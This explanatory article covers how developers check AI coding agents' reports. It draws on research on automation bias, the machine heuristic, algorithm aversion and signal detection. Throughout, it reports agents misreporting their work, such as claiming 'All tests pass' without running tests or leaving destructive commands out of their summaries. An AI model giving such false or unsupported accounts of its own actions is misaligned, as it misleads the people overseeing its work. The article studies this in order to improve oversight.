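# How people check what machines report, and what that means for human oversight

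## What does it mean to scrutinise a machine's report?

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as editing files, running commands or using websites, with little human input. When it finishes, it writes a message to the person who set the task, describing what it did and the result. That person often decides from the message alone whether to use the work. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people judge the output of machines, especially in cockpits and control rooms. Computer scientists now ask the same questions about agents.

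Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, which writes and changes software, to repair a fault in an invoicing program, then leaves for a meeting. Forty minutes later, the agent finishes with a message that ends "All tests pass". Tests are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the correct ones, so the message seems to show that the repair works. But the agent only searched the text of the test files and never ran any tests.

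The invoicing program is an invented example, but similar mismatches occur in real sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass." after twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search over test files. Such clear mismatches may be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations in eighteen short runs each. It counted the runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without running any, left a destructive command out of its message, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Most configurations never did any of these, but Claude Code did so in two runs and Gemini CLI in five. However, those were small jobs with one-line instructions, and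 a forty-minute job gives the agent's report more chances to differ from its work.

### Plan, log, report and trace

Before it starts, an agent usually writes a *plan*, either in prose or in a task list provided by the surrounding software. For example, it might plan to read the invoice code, correct the rounding, and run the tests. The agent doesn't have to follow the plan. Where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned an average of 28% of its steps.

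While the agent works, the software around it keeps a *log* of its actions, such as each file it reads or changes and each command it runs. The agent's actions trigger the log entries, but the agent writes the *report* itself, usually as its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that this is unusual in the history of automation. They compare a pilot, who reads instruments that an engineer designed, with a developer, who reads an account written by the process whose behaviour it describes.

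The *trace* is the record of the agent's work that the interface shows the user. The interface's designers decide what to include, such as log entries, running commentary, screenshots or a version of the model's reasoning. A trace can therefore mix material that the agent wrote with material that it did not. It can also include little or none of the agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained any separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the text summarised the reasoning rather than reproducing it.

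In the invoicing example, the agent's plan includes "run the tests" and its report includes "All tests pass", but the log has no record of a test run. A developer who compares the plan with the report will find that they agree, but this is little evidence that the tests ran, because the agent wrote both.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report becomes the main account of what has changed, because developers seldom follow a long task action by action. Later agents that pick up the work may depend on it too. Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it makes false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results, and they found at least one such claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. An unsupported claim may still be true. The invoicing tests might pass if somebody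 ran them, but the agent had no grounds for its claim. In what follows, a report counts as false if it contains either kind of claim, and true otherwise.

A report can be true even when the work it describes is bad. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, compared the agents' own final tests with hidden tests. The agents' code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of the stages that ended with their own tests passing, and in 50.4% of all stages. So even if the agent had run its tests and reported the result correctly, the developer would have learned rather little about whether the invoices were right.

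### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and detection

Research has often used the single word "trust" for several things involved in how the developer responds to the report. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on the report by sending the repaired program to customers. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a developer with a deadline may release a repair that they have doubts about.

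Scrutiny means looking for evidence, beyond the claim itself, that could show the claim to be false. Searching the log for the command that starts the tests counts, because the search could come up empty. Rereading the report does not, however carefully the developer reads. Asking the agent whether it is sure is a borderline case, because the question may prompt it to look again but its answer is one more claim. Detection is finding the error. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user scrutinised this claim by restarting the server, and detected the error easily because the same missing-table errors appeared as before. When the user challenged the agent, it found that its routine was discarding every database instruction.

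Studies that blur these terms can seem to contradict each other when they have measured different things. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from research on explainable AI. Lai and Tan, who defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, found that explanations raised trust in a system that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Cheng and colleagues, who measured trust with a questionnaire, found that explaining a university admissions algorithm did not change people's trust in it.

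People can also distrust a machine and still not check it. Sonar's *State of Code*, a survey of more than 1,100 developers, found that 96% did not fully trust AI output, while 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). Sonar sells code-review tools, so it has a commercial interest in this gap. The figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, since "not fully" covers everything from slight doubt to complete distrust, and a developer who does not always verify may still do so nine times in ten. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 38% said AI-generated code takes longer to review than a colleague's, which may be why some developers skip the check.

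A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems and 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The 66% figure concerns AI at work, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

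Checking a report does not guarantee finding its errors. Suppose the developer opens the log, sees a dozen lines that mention test files, and concludes that the tests ran, although the log contains evidence that they did not. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed this kind of misreading in a laboratory study of people programming with an agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden flaw. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that could have revealed the flaw, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people believe they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the flaw). Neither a questionnaire about how careful people felt nor a record of their clicks is enough to establish effective oversight.

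### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can accept a false report or reject a true one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the corresponding mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of the harm each can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Similarly, a developer who rejects a true report spends an afternoon repeating finished work.

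Invented figures make the relation between the two mistakes easier to see. Suppose that a reviewer reads 100 reports, of which 20 are false.

| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 12 (caught) | 8 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Reviewer accepts | 8 (missed) | 72 (rightly accepted) | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *catch rate* is the share of false reports that the reviewer rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true reports that the reviewer rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Each rate uses the total of its own column as the denominator, and you cannot work out one rate from the other.

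This reviewer accepts 80% of reports, but that acceptance rate is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. A reviewer who rejects exactly the 20 false reports has the same acceptance rate as one who rejects 20 true reports and accepts every false one. A reviewer who rejects 20 reports at random also accepts 80%, and will on average reject 4 false reports and 16 true ones, for a catch rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

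The acceptance rate can also change when the reviewer doesn't. If the agent improves and only 10 reports in 100 are false, a reviewer who still rejects 60% of false reports and 10% of true ones will reject 6 false and 9 true reports and accept the other 85. A manager who sees only the rise from 80 to 85 cannot tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has become less careful. The same ambiguity affects figures on how often users approve an agent's requests for permission. Usage records cannot resolve it, because they show a missed false report and a rightly accepted true one alike as acceptances. Researchers therefore plant errors so that they know which reports are false. Even then, many measure only one of the two kinds of mistake. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

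Overall accuracy does not show the difference either. The reviewer in the table judges 84 reports correctly. A colleague who rejects only four reports, all of them false, also gets 84 right, but has a catch rate of 20% rather than the reviewer's 60%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI-assisted decisions in general and uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, to separate two causes of such patterns. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on the same evidence).

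*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for sensitivity, here in words:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer in the table, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. For the reviewer who draws lots, it is zero. If the first reviewer becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling true reports from false ones, *d′* stays the same, and a catch rate of 80% comes with a false-alarm rate of about 24%. The reviewer then catches four more false reports but rejects about twelve more true ones. Telling reviewers to "be more careful" may only make them more suspicious in this way. These figures are less reliable when samples are small. A reviewer who catches all of three false reports has a catch rate of 100%,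 for which *z* is infinite, so analysts commonly add a half to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%.

How suspicious should a reviewer be? The same work derives the threshold that yields the most value. The reviewer should reject a report when the evidence is at least β times as probable if the report is false as it would be if the report were true, where

β = (share of true reports ÷ share of false reports) × (stake in a true report ÷ stake in a false one)

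The stake in a true report is the value of accepting it plus the loss from rejecting it, and the stake in a false one is the value of catching it plus the loss from missing it. With equal stakes and 20 false reports in 100, β is 4. With 5 in 100, β is 19, so a reviewer who objects less often as the agent improves may be behaving sensibly. If a false report carries eight times the stake of a true one, as it might when the invoices go to thousands of customers, β falls from 4 to one half, and the reviewer should reject even on evidence that slightly favours the agent. The formula takes the evidence as given, so it does not determine how much effort to spend gathering it.

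### Why oversight depends on detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as requiring people to monitor a system and intervene when something calls for action. To intervene, the overseer must recognise the need and have the means to act. Monitoring, in the paper's account, has three preconditions, any of which could be unmet in the invoicing example. The information must be available, so the developer needs access to the log. The developer must notice the relevant cue, which here is the absence of a command among many others. They must also interpret it correctly, which requires knowing that searching through test files does not run any tests.

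*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) aims to derive general conditions for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. The developer back from the meeting may well have three of these. They can undo the repair with one command, they are alert, and they want the invoices to be right. But if they have read only "All tests pass", they lack epistemic access and have no reason to undo the repair.

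## Do people believe a claim more because a machine made it?

A developer who has read only "All tests pass" also knows that a machine wrote it. Since about 2000, media researchers have tested whether this matters by attributing the same text or request to either a human or a machine. On average it matters little, though with news, people usually judge the machine's version slightly less favorably. But the averages combine people who expect machines to be accurate with people who don't, and tasks that seem suited to machines with tasks that seem to need a person.

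### How the machine heuristic works

The best-known theory comes from S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) argued that when the origin of online information is unclear, as when a friend emails a story that a newsgroup took from a newspaper's website, people judge it partly by features of the technology. MAIN stands for four groups of features: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Sundar places the *machine heuristic* under agency. It is a mental shortcut by which people assume a source has the qualities they associate with machines.

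The process starts with a cue that marks the source as a machine, such as a robotic voice or a byline that reads "algorithm reporter". The cue brings to mind a general rule the person already holds, such as that machines are impartial. The person then applies the rule to the claim and finds it more credible without having examined it. Sundar holds that people are usually unaware of doing this. If asked why they accept the message, they say that it just seems credible.

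A cue does not always have this effect. Sundar takes three conditions from earlier research on mental shortcuts: the person must have the cue in mind when making the judgement, the rule must come to mind easily, and it must be relevant to the question. The invoicing example could meet all three. The developer knows that an agent wrote the message, has years of experience with machines that count correctly, and is reading about test results. The rule would still mislead them, because "All tests pass" came from a language model that never started the test software, which does count correctly.

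Sundar notes that people can deliberately use a rule as a shortcut while still studying the content carefully, and that experience often refines such rules. A general rule about machines, such as "agents sometimes report tests that they didn't run," can also give a developer a reason to open the log.

The first evidence that people believe a claim more because a machine made it was thin. In an experiment published in 2001, Sundar and Clifford Nass gave people identical news stories and told them that news editors, a computer, other users or they themselves had selected the stories. People rated the stories higher in quality when a computer had supposedly chosen them than when editors had. Sundar later proposed the machine heuristic as the probable reason. Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer had no such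 advantage in credibility, liking or representativeness, and that choosing a story is a different task from writing one.

People's beliefs about machines can also make them trust machines less. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than people) from a negative one (machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements). They studied content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform should remove, and found that people who distrust other people tend to view machines more favourably. Fear of AI and political ideology also helped predict which belief a person would apply.

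For years, researchers measured these beliefs with their own statements. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a common scale through three surveys. They asked 270 people to describe machines in their own words, gave the resulting items to 448 others to see which answers went together, and confirmed the groupings with another 411. This produced a seven-item scale and six sets of descriptors, which they label expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone can think a machine is both fair and rigid, so labelling a result as machine-made may raise their confidence in it if it is a count and lower it if it is a judgement.

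### Experiments that change only the source

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book a flight with the help of either a machine agent or a human one. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the participants came from an online crowdsourcing site and dealt with the agent by chat. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details. People who dealt with the machine reported a stronger intention to give the details than people who dealt with the human.

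Sundar and Kim also asked participants how far they agreed with five statements about machines. Those whose answers showed a stronger belief in the machine heuristic were more willing than the others to disclose their details to the machine, but no more willing to disclose them to the human. If they had simply been more trusting people, they would have been more open with the human too. The experiment differs from a developer reading a report, because participants only stated an intention, and the question was whether the agent would keep a secret rather than whether it was telling the truth.

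Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, came closer to testing whether people think a claim is true. They recruited 477 people to read an article of about 240 words for or against gender-neutral language in Germany. The byline named a human journalist or a news algorithm, although a person had written both versions. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was. They also rated their agreement with statements such as "if a machine does a job, then the work was error-free". The main analysis covered the 394 who held an opinion on the topic.

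On average, these readers trusted the two bylines about equally, but which one a reader trusted more depended on their beliefs about machines. The regression coefficients imply that a reader with a low belief score of 2 trusted the human byline about half a point more, while a reader with a score of 6 trusted the algorithm almost 0.4 of a point more. Predicted trust in the two bylines is equal at a score of about 4.3, and the average reader scored 3.8, so the opposite reactions nearly cancelled out. Without the belief questions, the byline would have appeared to have no effect.

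Wischnewski and Krämer also conclude that readers trusted the human author more once the analysis accounts for these beliefs. This conclusion is doubtful because the coefficient behind it seems to describe a reader with a belief score of zero, on a scale that starts at one.

Whether readers agreed with the article had a much larger effect than the byline. Those whose opinion it supported rated it more than a point higher than those whose opinion it opposed. Wischnewski and Krämer had expected an algorithm's byline to make unwelcome arguments more credible, because people would see less of an agenda behind them. The byline made no difference to trust in unwelcome arguments. It lowered trust in welcome ones, though readers still trusted these more. Developers hope to read "All tests pass", so if the pattern carries over to agents' reports, whether they believe the message may depend more on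 what it says than on who wrote it.

The way a machine describes its work can also affect whether people think of it as objective or as lacking human judgement. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults a human or AI fact-checker that flagged misinformation. The fact-checker relied on evidence, relied on typical features of fake news, or gave no explanation. Trust depended on how strongly the interface evoked the belief that algorithms are objective and precise, and the belief that they lack human judgement. People thought of the lack of human judgement more often when the fact-checker relied on evidence, even though they understood that method better than the feature-based one. By the same logic, people might trust a report more because a machine made it if the report counts passed tests, but less if it calls the invoice layout "clear and professional".

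Sundar expected human features in an interface to weaken the machine heuristic and make users feel they are dealing with a social being instead. A coding agent is a machine that writes fluent prose in the first person, so a reader could respond to it both as a machine and as a social being.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers who study decisions have asked the related question of whether people take advice from an algorithm as readily as from a person. Two of their best-known papers seem to give opposite answers.

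In the forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants first watched an algorithm make predictions. All participants then chose whether to tie their payment to the future predictions of the algorithm or of a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm had less confidence in it and chose it less often, although it forecast better than the human. This held even among participants who had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues think this happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

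In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, although they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. The weight of advice is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first says 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Lay people gave too little weight to advice from either source.

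One difference between the two papers that may explain their results is whether people had seen the machine make mistakes. The evidence for this is fairly direct, because Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the algorithm perform with people who had not. A developer who catches an agent falsely reporting "All tests pass" may well doubt the next such report, but one who never checks sees no errors and has no reason to lose confidence. A long run of apparently good work may make that developer even less watchful.

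Expertise may also matter. In its literature review, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field concerned, citing Logg and colleagues among others. Professional developers might therefore trust an agent less than the lay participants in most of these studies would. This does not make experts better judges of advice, since someone who discounts all advice will discount good advice too.

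The type of task has attracted the most research. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that consumers expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a large meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) called *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, argue instead that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and also see no need for it to treat them as individuals. The meta-analysis covered more than 82,000 reactions from 163 studies, across 93 kinds of decision (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). For example, people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

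Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median on both dimensions, and the table gives the average preference in each resulting group. The figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Positive values mean people preferred AI.

| | Individual treatment seems less necessary | Individual treatment seems more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
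| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

A report on software tests probably belongs in the top left cell, where the preference for AI is modest and varies a good deal. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of new studies in that cell would find values between −0.26 and 0.66, so quite a few would still find a preference for humans. They also found that sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they are does not work as well. When AI seemed more capable, people slightly preferred it even for emotional tasks (0.18), which counts against the simple view that people trust machines with analytical tasks but not emotional ones.

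A second meta-analysis suggests that aversion is fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers (*d* = −0.21). The aversion weakened over two decades, especially for judgements of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies with more realistic conditions. Results from 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to how people react to an agent today.

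The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to tangible robots than to intangible algorithms. The conflict matters little for coding agents, which have no bodies, but it is a reason to treat such findings with caution, because they can depend on which studies a meta-analysis includes.

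### News with an AI label

News is the field where researchers have most often tested whether a written claim's author affects how much people believe it. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 4,473 participants, found no overall difference in credibility between automated and human-written news. That comparison mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the writing. In the experiments that isolated the effect of the label, readers rated articles higher for credibility, quality and readability when told that a human wrote them.

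Later reviews agree that readers find text slightly less credible when it is labeled as machine-written. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, found this across 30 experiments. A meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park found it for the credibility of both the source and the message. The two reviews differ on when the label matters most. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect when a human had in fact written the text, while Wang and Huang found that the label lowered readers' more general evaluations of the news mainly when a machine had written it.

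Many readers don't notice the byline. Waddell gave 820 people a short article on the weather or the stock market, with the byline "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". Half of them first saw a notice identifying the author as a human or an algorithm. About 98% of that half could later say which it was, compared with no more than 53% of the others. Only people who had seen the notice rated the article as more credible under the human byline, and the difference over the whole sample was small (5.24 against 5.04 on a seven-point scale). People who use an agent usually know that a machine wrote its reports, so experiments in which readers miss the byline may understate any effect that authorship has on these users.

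Waddell also tested the machine heuristic itself. If it works as Sundar describes, an algorithm's byline should strengthen readers' belief that algorithms are objective, and that belief should make the article more credible to them. People who held the belief did find the article somewhat more credible, but the byline did not significantly strengthen the belief. On average, people leaned towards disagreeing with it, rating their agreement at 2.89 out of 7. Waddell acknowledges that the test has a weakness, because people may rely on the belief without endorsing it when asked.

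People's trust can fall without changing how much they believe the content. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans news articles written by an AI system, with or without a label saying so. The label lowered trust, but readers did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news more and those who knew more about how journalists work. Listing the article's sources largely removed the drop. That result is reassuring only if the sources support the article, and trust ratings can't show whether anyone looked them up.

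Toff and Simon describe an experiment by Longoni and colleagues which suggests that an AI label mainly makes people more suspicious of headlines, rather than better at separating true ones from false ones. When readers believed that AI had written a headline, they rejected it more often, whether it was true or false. In the terms of signal detection theory, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rose, as they would if only the readers' response bias had changed.

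The Debrief reports on a later experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about topics such as food safety and heart health. A prominent notice that AI had generated the content made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false posts seem more credible, which narrowed the gap in perceived credibility between them.

People may distrust headlines labeled "AI-generated" partly because they assume AI did more of the work than it did. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes a study in which researchers gave some participants a definition of the label. Participants became sceptical when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they received no definition, but not when it said that AI had only improved the style.

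Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI as persuasive as humans overall. This gives developers little reason to expect users either to be on their guard against a machine's claims or to believe them blindly.

### Belief is not the same as checking

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people thought of a claim, and very few recorded whether anyone looked for evidence against it. A typical participant in a news experiment reads one page, has nothing to check it against, and rates it. Logg and colleagues and Dietvorst and colleagues went further and measured reliance on advice, but people can rely on advice whether or not they have checked it.

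Sundar's theory predicts less scrutiny, since a person who applies a shortcut can accept a message without examining it. But higher credibility ratings do not show that this happened. A developer may think an agent's report is probably true and still open the log because a mistake would be serious. Sonar's survey suggests that developers also sometimes doubt a machine's output and do not check it. Ratings may also exaggerate any preference for machines. MIT Sloan reports that in Qin and colleagues' data, people were more favourable to AI when a study measured attitudes than when it measured behaviour.

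A direct test would give developers the same false report, attributed to either an agent or a colleague, with the log available, and count how many open it. The closest of the source experiments, *When We Think "News Will Find Me"* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 244 people to receive news recommended by friends on social media, news editors or an algorithm. People tended to act on the algorithm's recommendations before reading the news. Those who generally expect important news to reach them without effort also tended to trust algorithms, and the machine heuristic helped to explain why. Reading a story is much less than checking whether it is true, but people who act on a story without reading it have no chance to notice errors in it.

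## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

A developer who has just started using a coding agent may open the log after every report, but after a few months of finding nothing wrong, may read "All tests pass" and move on. Researchers described this decline in checking in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone used AI agents, and many of them saw it as a failure of attention. A competing explanation is that people who check less are saving time sensibly, since most checks on a reliable machine find nothing. The first explanation suggests adding an alarm, while the second suggests making checks quicker or giving people a better idea of the risk.

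### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. These usually include watching the automation, which people do badly. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Operators monitor a machine less well when it has worked well for a long time. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

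Monitoring also takes knowledge that people gain by doing the work. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who only monitors doesn't develop that feel, and their skills fade with disuse. Similarly, the developer who returns from a forty-minute meeting did not follow the repair as it happened and must reconstruct it from the log.

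Bainbridge called it impossible for an operator to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operators. The operator is asked to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, but can only say whether they look acceptable. This applies only partly to agents, because a developer can run the tests to see whether they pass without needing better judgment than the agent.

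Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Coding agents often don't, and can leave a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most investment in training their operators. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and from experience in plants, and doesn't measure how much an automated aid lowers the chance that someone notices a fault.

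### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed others when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the other instruments were always right.

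The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the aid has not announced it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). An *error of commission* is following a wrong instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

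These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They believed that it missed almost one event in five and still failed to watch for the ones it missed. Evidently, warning people that a machine makes mistakes is not enough to make them check for those mistakes, even when they believe the warning.

The aid also improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. If every event mattered equally, the aid would have been worth having despite the errors it caused.

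Trained pilots make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine because of the display, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough.

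A developer can make both errors with an agent's report. The developer makes an error of omission if the report leaves out a deleted file and they never notice. Releasing the invoicing program because of the message "All tests pass", when the log contains no test run, is an error of commission.

### Attention, and trust that matches the machine

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable, and *automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking or using other evidence. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both come from how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when people also have a manual task to do. They shift their attention to that task, as the students with joysticks probably did. Complacency falls sharply when the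 machine's reliability varies instead of staying high. Both experts and novices show it, and practice does not remove it. Working in pairs does not prevent automation bias.

On this account, some people commit errors of commission because they never look at the other evidence, some because they look at it but discount it, and others because they look straight at it without taking it in. A developer who scrolls through the log may be making the last of these mistakes.

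Lee and See think trust takes the place of supervision when people cannot observe a machine directly. They wanted trust to match what the machine can do, and they distinguished several ways it can fail to. *Calibration* is the overall match, so a badly calibrated person trusts the machine too much or too little. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or to its state at a particular time.

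Suppose an agent gets 95% of small repairs right but only 60% of database changes. A developer who expects it to be right about 85% of the time on every task may be well calibrated on average, yet will check too many small repairs and too few database changes. They learn little about the agent's accuracy on database changes from a long run of correct small repairs. The agent's record may also become a poor predictor of its accuracy when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

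### When a check costs more than it saves

In the other explanation, the developer who stops opening the log has made a reasonable choice. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the report is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. *L* is the loss avoided by finding the error, equal to its cost later minus the cost of repairing it now, and *c* is the cost of the check.

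Suppose reading the log takes six minutes and reveals half of all errors, and each error found saves 200 minutes. If *p* is the chance that a report is wrong, a check saves 100 × *p* minutes on average, which is more time than it takes when *p* is above 6%. The developer initially treats every error rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. By a standard result in probability, the chance that the next report is wrong after *n* clean reports in a row is 1/(*n* + 2).

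| Clean reports so far | Believed chance that the next is wrong | Average saving from a check | Worth six minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 minutes | Yes |
| 5 | 14.3% | 14.3 minutes | Yes |
| 14 | 6.3% | 6.3 minutes | Yes |
| 15 | 5.9% | 5.9 minutes | No |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.9 minutes | No |

So the developer checks the fifteenth report, finds nothing wrong, and stops checking. To an observer, this would look the same as complacency, although the developer's attention has not lapsed.

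People can also choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who is more likely to find an error the longer they look, though each extra minute helps less than the one before. In the main example, an error that is present takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and leads to a loss of 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than a minute when 1% are.

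As the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a worker who checks optimally lets errors through at a constant rate of 0.85%. The better machine saves the worker time, but it does not make the finished work more accurate until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. A manager who sees people checking less as the machine improves therefore cannot conclude that more errors are getting through.

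### Where the rule misleads

The developer in the example miscounts because their check finds only half of the errors, so some of the fifteen "clean" reports may have been wrong. Allowing for this, the chance that the next report is wrong is about 2/(*n* + 2), or 12% after fifteen clean checks instead of 5.9%. Another check would save nearly 12 minutes on average, and the developer should keep checking until the 32nd clean report.

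Real checks may be worse than this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by an AI system caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the developer catches a quarter of errors, each check is worth less, and under the rule they stop after only seven clean reports. They would then put the chance of an error in the next report at 11%, when it should be about 35%. Someone who is worse at checking stops sooner under this rule, and their clean record is weaker evidence that the machine is reliable.

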